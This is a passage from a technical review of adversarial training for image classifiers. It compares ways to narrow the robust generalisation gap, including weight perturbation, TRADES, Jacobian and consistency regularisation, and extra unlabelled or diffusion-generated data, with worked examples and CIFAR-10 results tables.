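| 0 | 82.41 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
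| 0.3 | 82.89 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |

The strongest of these penalties narrowed the gap most but gave the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, lower even than training without S2O. About two thirds of this narrowing came from lower training accuracy. The weakest penalty gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy, a gain of 1.4 points.

S2O adds little to methods that already generalise better. Adding it to TRADES and AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.4% in the 18-layer network but lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9% in a wide one. When Jin and colleagues applied S2O to a network trained with a million generated images, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.4%. These changes are close to the sampling error of the test set.

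### Is flatness the cause?

AWP improves robustness and leads to flatter minima, but it also makes the network fit its training images much less closely. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, it raised adversarial training error from 10.7% to 43.1%. The looser fit alone could both reduce robust overfitting and make the minimum flatter. The flat networks in their comparison generally had high training error, whether or not the training method aimed for flatness.

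A flatter minimum does not reliably make a network more robust. When Wu and colleagues raised γ to 0.02, they got their flattest minimum and narrowest gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. They also trained with random weight changes instead of worst-case ones. The random changes had to be as large as the weights to make the minimum about as flat as AWP did with γ = 0.005. Changes that large severely reduced robust training accuracy, and test accuracy fell too.

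*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar limit. Small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, but large ones made it worse. The paper attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and suggests that large perturbations use up capacity the network needs to resist attacks on its inputs.

A direct test would compare networks that fit the attacked training images equally well but differ in flatness. The grouped comparison by Kim and colleagues comes closest. Among networks with nearly the same adversarial training loss, the measure of average-case flatness had a correlation of only −0.12 with the gap, and again flatter networks had slightly wider gaps. The size of the input gradient had a stronger correlation, −0.35, but networks with *larger* gradients had narrower gaps, so penalising the gradient would not necessarily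 help. AWP is therefore worth using for its measured gains at the best checkpoint, but whether flatness produces those gains is unproven.

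## Does making the outputs smoother close the gap?

Adversarial weight perturbation keeps the loss steady when the weights change, but an attacker changes the image. A more direct regulariser keeps the network's predictions steady when the image changes. TRADES penalises the difference between predictions on an image and its attacked version, and Jacobian regularisation penalises steep slopes in the outputs with respect to the image. Consistency regularisation trains the network to match an average of its earlier versions or its own predictions on other views of the image.

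### Deriving TRADES from the boundary error

TRADES starts from the identity that adversarial error is natural error plus boundary error. A count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both terms with smooth upper bounds. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the network predicts the sign of a single score f(x). Let φ be a decreasing function that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t).

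If the network misclassifies x, then y·f(x) is zero or negative and φ(y·f(x)) is at least 1. The average of φ(y·f(x)) is therefore at least the natural error. If an allowed change carries x across the boundary to x′, the scores f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. Adding the two limits gives

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\left(y f(x)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \varphi\left(f(x) f(x')/\lambda\right)\right]$$

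The published theorem has a sharper version of the natural term. For more than two classes, TRADES keeps the same structure but uses cross-entropy for the natural term and, in most implementations, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the other. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With f(x) now standing for the predicted probabilities and β for 1/λ, the objective is

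$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x), y\right) + \beta \max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right)\right]$$

The attack in TRADES searches for the image on which the prediction changes most, regardless of the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the attack has to start from a tiny random displacement. If the attack leaves the predicted probabilities of a misclassified image unchanged, the second term is zero and only the first term penalises the mistake.

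Zhang and colleagues checked the bound by training a network to separate the digits 1 and 3. The measured adversarial error was about 0.6%. The bound was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher, but that made it roughly twice the measured error.

The KL divergence can also penalise harmless changes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives the right one a probability of 0.9 both before and after an attack. Before the attack, half of the other classes share 0.09 and the rest share 0.01, and the attack swaps the two totals. No wrong class gets more than about 0.0002, yet the divergence is 0.18. *THAT* (2021) argues that such near-zero probabilities dominate the TRADES penalty when there are many classes. It proposes comparing the network's internal features by their inner product, which depends mostly on the large entries.

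### How β moves the natural and adversarial losses

Suppose an image contains evidence that no attack can alter, which adds 1 to the score for the right class. It also contains a fragile pattern to which the network gives weight w, adding w to the score. An attacker can reverse the pattern, which lowers the score from 1 + w to 1 − w. The logistic function turns scores into probabilities. The table gives the w that minimises the TRADES loss for each of three values of β.

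| β | w | Score, unaltered | Score, attacked | Natural loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

At β = 0.1 the network is confident about the unaltered image but misclassifies the attacked one. At β = 6 it barely uses the fragile pattern. Its adversarial loss is a third of its value at β = 0.1, but its natural loss is nearly four times as high.

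Real networks behave similarly. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, natural test accuracy fell from 91.3% at β = 0.1 to 87.0% at β = 1 and 81.7% at β = 5, while robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%. Raising β from 4 to 5 lowered natural accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

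The derivation doesn't address generalisation, because it concerns averages over the population, while training lowers the same averages over the training images. TRADES can push the class boundary away from every training image and still leave it close to new ones, so the excess gap can remain. Rice and colleagues found that most of TRADES's original advantage over PGD training came from stopping early.

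### Wider networks need a larger β

The best β depends on the network. In the same experiments, a wide residual network gained 7.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.7 points of natural accuracy when β rose from 1 to 6. The narrower 18-layer network gained 6.0 and lost 5.3 when β rose from 1 to 5.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that, at a fixed β, wider networks are more accurate on unaltered images but their predictions are less stable under attack. A β tuned on a small network is therefore too low for a wide one.

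Results on MNIST by Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion, though their two convolutional networks may differ in more than width. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy from 96.7% to 93.7%, while its adversarial gap shrank from 1.3 to 0.4 points. The same change slightly raised the larger network's robust accuracy, from 98.5% to 98.7%.

### Why an accurate and robust classifier should exist

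If an adversarial perturbation could turn an image of one class into an image of another, no amount of smoothing could make a classifier both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in four image collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. One of the collections, Restricted ImageNet, contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

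| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, so the allowed sets around images of different classes don't overlap. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

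Yang and colleagues use this separation to construct a classifier, assuming that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class, the classifier takes the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class and divides it by r. It then chooses the class with the lowest result. An unaltered image of a cat gets 0 for cat and at least 2 for every other class. An attack of size r changes each number by at most 1, so cat stays at or below 1 and the others stay at or above 1. An attack smaller than r cannot change the answer, because cat stays below 1 and the others stay above it.

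This works because the function is locally Lipschitz with constant 1/r, which limits its slope only near the images. Robustness needs both this limit and a large enough lead for the right class.

### What separation leaves open about learning

The classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a class, but a learner has only the training images. Using only those gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which can fail even when the classes are well separated. For example, a new cat photograph might be 0.30 from the closest training cat and 0.25 from the closest training dog. The rule would label it a dog, even though both distances are far above twice the CIFAR-10 radius.

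The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, though Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that such pairs must be rare if none appears in the test sets. Separation therefore suggests that the trade-off on these benchmarks is probably avoidable, but it doesn't bound how many images a network needs to learn the robust solution.

Smoother networks did not generalise much better in these experiments. The measure of smoothness was local Lipschitzness, estimated on test images by searching for the perturbation that changed the outputs most relative to its size. Lower values mean smoother networks. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.031. Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss and uses no adversarial training.

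| Training | Lipschitz estimate | Robust training accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) | Adversarial gap (points) | Natural gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 3.9 | 14.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 88.3 | 43.7 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 94.3 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 14.5 |

Increasing β from 1 to 6 more than halved the Lipschitz estimate and raised robust test accuracy by 4.9 points. The adversarial gap fell by only 1.9 points, because robust accuracy rose on the training images too. The excess gap fell from 29.8 to 28.2 points.

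Gradient regularisation produced a network about as smooth as one trained using TRADES with β = 1, but half as robust. A small perturbation can still change a smooth network's prediction when its top two classes are nearly tied, so the Lipschitz estimate alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

### Jacobian regularisation

The Jacobian is a table of how fast each class score changes with each input value. Penalising its size makes the scores less sensitive to changes in the input, and doesn't require running an attack at each training step. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) derives the penalty from the adversarial loss.

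Over a small distance, the loss rises by roughly its gradient times the change in the image. An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can therefore add about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The gradient of the loss combines the Jacobian with the loss's sensitivity to each class score, and for cross-entropy no such sensitivity exceeds 1. This gives

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\left(f(x'),y\right) \;\lesssim\; \ell\left(f(x),y\right) + \varepsilon \sum_{k,j}\left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

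The training loss is the right-hand side with an adjustable factor λ in front of the penalty. For ℓ2 attacks, Wu and Li use the sum of the squared slopes. The limit is approximate because a deep network's slopes change as the image changes. It is exact for a linear classifier, whose slopes are constant.

The limit on the loss under attack can be very loose, which is why λ is needed. For example, suppose a linear classifier has one score, which is 2 for the right class, and absolute slopes that sum to 30. An attack with a radius of 0.031 lowers the score by 0.93 and raises the logistic loss from 0.13 to 0.29, but the limit is 1.06.

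Wu and Li also bound the generalisation gap of this regularised loss. If r is the average size of the Jacobian on the training images, R the largest pixel value, P the number of weights and n the number of training images, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order

$$r\,(R + \lambda\varepsilon)\sqrt{P/n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Smaller slopes lower the bound for natural and adversarial loss alike. Wu and Li infer that the adversarial gap is larger than the natural one because its bound has an extra term, but a larger upper limit doesn't imply a larger gap. Their own MNIST network has about 110,000 weights, 1,000 training images and an average Jacobian size of 77 at the strongest ℓ∞ penalty. With the published constants, the bound on its gap is above 20,000, while typical cross-entropy losses are in single figures. The bound also applies to the regularised loss, so it says nothing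 direct about the adversarial gap itself.

Their experiments used that small network and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, a tenth of the usual MNIST radius. The penalty strength in the table is λε.

| Penalty strength | Natural accuracy, training → test (%) | Robust accuracy, training → test (%) | Natural gap (points) | Adversarial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 → 89.5 | 84.7 → 70.3 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
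| 0.001 | 100 → 92.7 | 100 → 87.2 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| 0.005 | 100 → 92.8 | 99.7 → 88.7 | 7.2 | 11.0 |

The penalty improved both natural and robust test accuracy, with robust accuracy rising by 18 points. Robust accuracy also rose on the training images, so the adversarial gap narrowed by much less than that. The excess gap was 3.9 points without the penalty and 3.8 with the stronger penalty, so the adversarial gap narrowed almost entirely because natural generalisation improved.

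These results compare Jacobian regularisation with ordinary training on very little data, not with PGD training. They also don't include the best and final checkpoints, so we can't tell from these results how Jacobian regularisation affects robust overfitting. The weak CIFAR-10 result for gradient regularisation is discouraging but inconclusive because, as Wu and Li point out, the gradient of the loss becomes small whenever the loss is small, even if the class scores still have steep slopes.

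### Consistency regularisation

Consistency regularisation comes from semi-supervised learning, where some images have no labels. It penalises a network for giving different predictions on two versions of the same image. TRADES is one instance, where the two versions are the unaltered image and the attacked one.

A method by Tack and colleagues compares two augmentations, which are random crops or flips of one image. It attacks each augmented copy and adds to the adversarial training loss

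$$\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\left(f(x_1'),\, f(x_2')\right)$$

where x₁′ and x₂′ are the attacked copies and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. A network that has memorised one crop of an image has to give the same answer for another.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, compare the network with a "mean teacher", a copy whose weights θ_t are a running average of the network's own weights θ_s. The student's loss is

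$$\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x';\theta_s), y\right) + \lambda\left\|f(x';\theta_s) - f(x;\theta_t)\right\|^2$$

The student receives the attacked image, and the teacher receives the unaltered one. The comparison starts at epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops and robust overfitting usually begins, and λ rises gradually to 30.

The penalty raises the loss when the student becomes too certain about a single training image. If there are two classes and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.70, the student's loss is lowest when it gives that class 0.71. Without the penalty, the loss would keep falling as the student's probability approached 1. The teacher slowly follows the student, so the probability that minimises the loss can rise during training.

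The averaging itself seems to matter little for overfitting. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the student as its own teacher, the adversarial gap was almost the same and robust test accuracy caught up by the end of training. A squared difference also narrowed the gap more than a KL divergence.

### Softened labels and self-distillation

Another way to discourage certainty is to change the label. In self-distillation, a student network learns partly from the predictions of a teacher that has the same architecture and has already finished training on the same images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*, combined this idea with weight averaging. With one teacher g, the basic loss is

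$$(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x'), y\right) + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\left(g(x')\,\|\,f(x')\right)$$

Up to a constant, this is the cross-entropy with a softer label that mixes the original label and the teacher's prediction. If the teacher predicts 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox for an image labelled cat, and μ is 0.5, the new label is 85% cat, 10% dog and 5% fox. The student's loss increases if it becomes more than 85% certain that the image is a cat. Uniform label smoothing would give dog and lorry the same probability, whereas the teacher's prediction gives more to the classes that the image resembles.

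Temporal ensembling uses the network's own past predictions instead of a separate teacher. It averages the predictions for each training image over earlier epochs and penalises the squared difference between the current prediction and that average.

### The effect on the late decline

Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. Robust accuracy is the highest reached at any checkpoint, and the adversarial gap is measured under ten-step PGD at the end of training.

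| Training | Natural accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, best (%) | Adversarial gap, final (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.62 | 46.96 | 42.05 |
| + self-distillation and weight averaging | 83.63 | 49.22 | 20.77 |
| + temporal ensembling | 82.56 | 50.30 | 18.76 |
| + agreement between augmentations | 84.73 | 49.16 | 17.64 |
| + mean teacher | 83.56 | 50.75 | 17.41 |
| TRADES | 82.69 | 49.57 | 26.17 |
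| + agreement between augmentations | 82.94 | 49.34 | 12.25 |
| + mean teacher | 82.36 | 51.16 | 15.50 |

All four additions to PGD training at least halved the gap. They also improved the best checkpoint by 2 to 4 points, which early stopping cannot do. TRADES with agreement between augmentations had the narrowest gap in the table, at 12.25 points, but slightly lower AutoAttack accuracy than TRADES alone.

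The table doesn't give the drop from the best to the final checkpoint, but other figures allow a rough estimate for the mean teacher. Its best accuracy under ten-step PGD was 56.25% and its gap was 17.41 points, so its final robust training accuracy was at most 73.7%. In the experiments on adversarial weight perturbation, PGD training of a similar network ended at 84% on training images and 43% on test images. If the runs are comparable, at least 10 of the 25 points by which the gap narrowed came from a looser fit to the training images, and up to 14 came from better final test accuracy, mostly because test accuracy fell less, or not at all, late in training.

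Dong and colleagues still provide the clearest measurement of the drop. Their tuned soft labels almost removed it, while a fixed mixture left about two fifths of it, so the amount of softening matters. Lee and colleagues also improved their results by softening the labels of hard images more than those of easy ones.

The mean teacher also raised AutoAttack accuracy on other datasets, from 24.1% to 26.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 46.4% to 50.7% on SVHN. The final gap on CIFAR-100 was still 36 points.

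### Do these penalties only make the network less confident?

Soft labels and consistency penalties discourage confident predictions by design, and adversarial training already lowers confidence. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, argue that this lower confidence makes a network robust but also reduces its natural accuracy.

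Wen and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing radius. As the radius grew, the margins on natural test images crowded around zero, where two classes are tied. Each layer's weights also stretched different directions by more similar amounts. They conjecture that the middle layers cannot separate adversarial changes from real differences between classes, so the network damps both. More test images then end up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

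On natural images, the gap between training and test *loss* shrank, but test error rose, and on CIFAR-10 the gap in error rates grew. This can happen when a network becomes less confident. In an invented example, network A gives the correct class 99% probability on every training image and on 90% of test images. It gets the other 10% wrong, giving the correct class only 1%. Network B gives the correct class 80% probability on every training image and on 85% of test images. It gets the other 15% wrong, giving the correct class 20%. B makes more mistakes, but its test loss is lower (0.43 against 0.47) and its loss gap is less than half as large (0.21 against 0.46), because the loss penalises less confident mistakes less. A reader who sees only the loss gap could therefore mistake lower confidence for better generalisation.

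But low confidence alone cannot explain either the robustness or the lost accuracy. Halving every class score lowers confidence without changing any predicted class, with or without an attack. The accuracy must depend on which evidence the network stops using. In the TRADES example above, natural loss rises because the network stops using a pattern that helps on unaltered images.

A penalty's effect on natural accuracy also depends on how and when it is applied. The mean teacher raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. On SVHN, natural accuracy rose from 89.0% to 91.7%. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues applied the penalty from the first epoch instead of the hundredth, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.5% rather than 83.6%, and AutoAttack accuracy was also a point lower. Smoothing before the network has learned useful features seems to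 do more harm than smoothing afterwards. But natural accuracy can fall even with the later start. In a wide residual network with PGD training, the mean teacher lowered it from 86.8% to 84.5%.

### Letting predictions change without changing the answer

*Robust Alignment* proposes a different way to keep natural accuracy. Robustness requires the predicted class to stay the same within the allowed set, but the network's internal representation can still change with the image. Forcing the representation to stay fixed may complicate the class boundary for no benefit.

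The paper first trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and picked out the training images close to the boundary, meaning those that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Weakening the attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, barely affected robustness, and an appropriate weak attack improved natural accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The full attack on images near the boundary therefore seems to reduce natural accuracy while adding little robustness.

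The resulting method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses a weaker attack on such images and adds a consistency penalty. It makes two augmented copies x₁ and x₂ of an image, attacks both to get x₁′ and x₂′, and blends the attacked copies in proportions λ and 1 − λ. The penalty is

$$\left\|f\left(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\right) - \left[\lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f(x_2)\right]\right\|^2$$

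so the prediction for the blend should match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked copies.

The theory behind the penalty is limited. Its main theorem applies in the limit as the attack radius shrinks to zero, and the resulting formula contains only second and higher derivatives. A linear function therefore has zero penalty in that limit, however steep it is, even though attackers exploit steepness. Any protection against attacks must come from the attacked copies, which are not part of the theorem.

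The table gives natural accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs at the best checkpoint. "Augmentation consistency" is the method of Tack and colleagues.

| Dataset and network | PGD training (%) | Augmentation consistency (%) | RAAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 87.49 / 50.96 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
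| CIFAR-100, 18-layer | 56.56 / 25.02 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| CIFAR-100, wide | 59.95 / 27.27 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 18-layer | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |

Compared with PGD training, RAAT raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points in every row, and natural accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. This is good evidence that a smoothness penalty need not reduce natural accuracy. RAAT's advantage over augmentation consistency is much less certain, because in the 18-layer networks the differences are at most 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

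RAAT also improved a stronger method, ReBAT, which already averages weights. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Self-distillation with weight averaging had higher natural accuracy, at 84.06%, but lower AutoAttack accuracy, at 49.82%. These results show a somewhat better balance between natural and robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. They don't include robust training accuracy or final test accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether RAAT narrows the adversarial gap or prevents the late decline.

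## Does more data close the gap?

Most of the regularisers discussed so far use the same 50,000 training images. If robustness requires more examples than natural accuracy, as in the two-Gaussian model, adding examples is a more direct remedy. Researchers have tried altered copies of the existing photographs, new unlabelled photographs, and images from generative models.

### Altering the existing images

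Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square in each training image. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% ship gets the label 70% cat, 30% ship. Rice and colleagues tested both methods at a range of strengths on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network. The table gives the results for each method at its best strength.

| Method | Best adversarial test error (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) |
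|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| Cutout, 14-pixel square | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |

Both methods ended with errors well below the weight penalties' 53.0% and 55.2%, but about 2 points above early stopping. Neither clearly improved the best checkpoint. As with the weight penalties, the network still overfit at weak settings and underfit at strong ones. In the flatness experiments of Stutz and colleagues, AutoAugment similarly lowered the final error much more than the early-stopped error.

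Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that augmentation helped more when combined with weight averaging. A likely reason is that augmentation delays overfitting, so the weights being averaged come from better networks. Wang and colleagues reported that the combination helped less when training also used a large external set of images.

### Why stability needs no labels

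Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a bound that resembles the split into natural and boundary error:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) \le R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + P\left[\text{some } x' \in B(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq f(x)\right]$$

The last term measures instability by comparing two predictions of the same network. This comparison requires no labels, so training can reduce the term on unlabelled images.

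Instability is slightly larger than boundary error because it also counts misclassified images whose predictions an attack can change. The bound therefore exceeds the true adversarial error by at most the natural error. For the early CIFAR-10 network, which has 13% natural error and 53% adversarial error, the bound lies between 53% and 66%.

The instability in this bound is defined over the whole data distribution, and a network that is stable on every unlabelled training image can still be unstable on new ones. The bound does not specify how many unlabelled images would prevent that.

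The two-Gaussian model illustrates why labels may not be the scarce part of the data. In the earlier worked example, with 10,000 coordinates, one labelled example gave a natural error of 0.004% but an adversarial error of 53%. That classifier is accurate enough to label new inputs. If it labels three more, the chance that any of those labels is wrong is less than 1 in 5,000. When the learner averages all four examples, the adversarial error falls to about 0.03%, the same as with four true labels.

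Zhai and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their learner finds the direction along which the unlabelled points spread out most, roughly the line through the two class centres. It then uses a single labelled example to determine which end is positive. If the number of unlabelled points is at least of order d, this gives at most 1% adversarial error with high probability for a radius up to 1/2. That is many more points than the about √d labelled examples needed to achieve the same error, though the worked example suggests that far fewer unlabelled points can be enough.

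### Self-training on unlabelled photographs

Two other groups reached the same idea independently in 2019: Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Self-training works as follows:

1. Train a network normally on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict a class for each unlabelled image. This prediction becomes the image's pseudo-label.
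3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true.

The method relies on natural accuracy being easier to reach than robustness. It needs a good first network, because wrong labels can make a network more vulnerable to attack.

Zhai and colleagues use one network throughout. On labelled images, they minimise the usual adversarial loss. On unlabelled images, they take the network's current prediction as the label, attack the image with seven steps of PGD, and penalise the network if its prediction changes. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with most of the training labels hidden. The last column gives the share of correctly classified test images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

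| Training images | Natural test accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) | Share that withstood the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labelled | 60.57 | 30.54 | 50.4 |
| 5,000 labelled, 45,000 unlabelled | 60.46 | 33.54 | 55.5 |
| 10,000 labelled | 73.79 | 37.48 | 50.8 |
| 10,000 labelled, 40,000 unlabelled | 73.35 | 42.48 | 57.9 |
| 50,000 labelled | 85.40 | 49.99 | 58.5 |

With 10,000 labels, the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 5 points, two fifths of what the missing labels would have added. Natural accuracy did not improve, so the whole gain came from lower boundary error. The last column supports the theory, because the network with 10,000 labels was almost as stable on the images it recognised as the network with all 50,000. Most of its remaining shortfall in robust accuracy came from recognising fewer images.

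Unlabelled data did not remove the need for a strong attack during training. When Zhai and colleagues used one attack step instead of seven, natural accuracy rose to 78.64% but robust accuracy fell to 2.27%.

These unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself, so they matched the test set as closely as possible. Rice and colleagues tested the more realistic case by adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs from the Tiny Images collection to the full training set. The best checkpoint had 40.2% adversarial test error, 6.5 points lower than the best checkpoint without the extra images. None of the other methods they tested for reducing overfitting clearly improved on early stopping.

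The average over the last five epochs was 47.1%, but Rice and colleagues attribute this mainly to large swings between epochs (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) rather than a steady decline. The swings were far larger than the test set's sampling error, so they were real changes in the network. Early stopping therefore still mattered, as a way to pick a good epoch. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, however, a network trained with extra unlabelled images did as well at the end of training as with early stopping.

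### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Wang and colleagues used one trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. It generated images of a requested class, so each image came with a label. For their set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the top fifth of each class, as scored by a normally trained classifier.

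In each training batch, 20% or 30% of the images were original photographs and the rest were generated. An epoch was still 50,000 images, so the extra data did not lengthen training. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for a wide residual network after 400 epochs. The second column is calculated from the batch proportions.

| Generated images | Times each one appears | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, final (%) | Natural accuracy, final (%) |
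|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 | 82.59 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 85.47 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 87.47 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 89.48 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 90.58 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 90.89 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 91.15 |

The drop after the best checkpoint shrank from 9 points to nothing. With 200,000 images it had almost disappeared, even though the network still saw each generated image about 70 times, so avoiding robust overfitting does not require an unlimited supply of new images. The best checkpoint also improved by 10 points, far more than with any regulariser on the original images.

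Adding images beyond 500,000 raised robust accuracy by less than 2 points. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the size of the network. A larger network, trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images, reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% natural accuracy.

With more data, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, so the adversarial gap narrowed. Stronger weight penalties also loosened the fit to the training images, but they did not improve test accuracy.

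Regularisers added little once there were plenty of images. With a million generated images, cutout, AutoAugment and four other kinds of augmentation all gave between 62.8% and 63.4% AutoAttack accuracy, and none beat ordinary crops and flips. Label smoothing added half a percentage point. Every run also used weight averaging, so we can't tell from this comparison whether weight averaging still helped.

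### Is generated data really new?

A generator trained on 50,000 photographs can produce new images by combining a pose from one with a background from another. Adversarial training on these images then has to keep predictions stable at many more points. But the generator is unlikely to produce a kind of lorry that is missing from the photographs.

Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs taken from ImageNet, suggest how much this matters. Without generated images, a wide network reached 21.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised accuracy to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Much of the larger gain probably came from the additional real photographs used to train the second generator.

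The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Researchers usually measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. AutoAttack accuracy was 63.35% with one million images of FID 1.82, but 57.78% with images of FID 35.54. Gowal and colleagues had needed 100 million images from an older generator, with an FID of about 3.3, to reach 63.38% with the same architecture.

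### Vision transformers

Wide residual networks had long held the best results on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, usually needs more data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers on the images Wang and colleagues had generated. They reported 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy and 95.76% natural accuracy for their largest model, which they trained for 10,000 epochs and tested at the last checkpoint, without early stopping.

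They also trained a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images. Its robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with the original photographs alone, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with generated images only. The network in the generated-only run was trained on each of the 50 million images roughly once. Its natural accuracy was 94.41%, still about 21 points higher than its robust accuracy.

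### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked what still larger networks and datasets would achieve. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the test loss, which here is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images. With the constants they obtained, the main formula is

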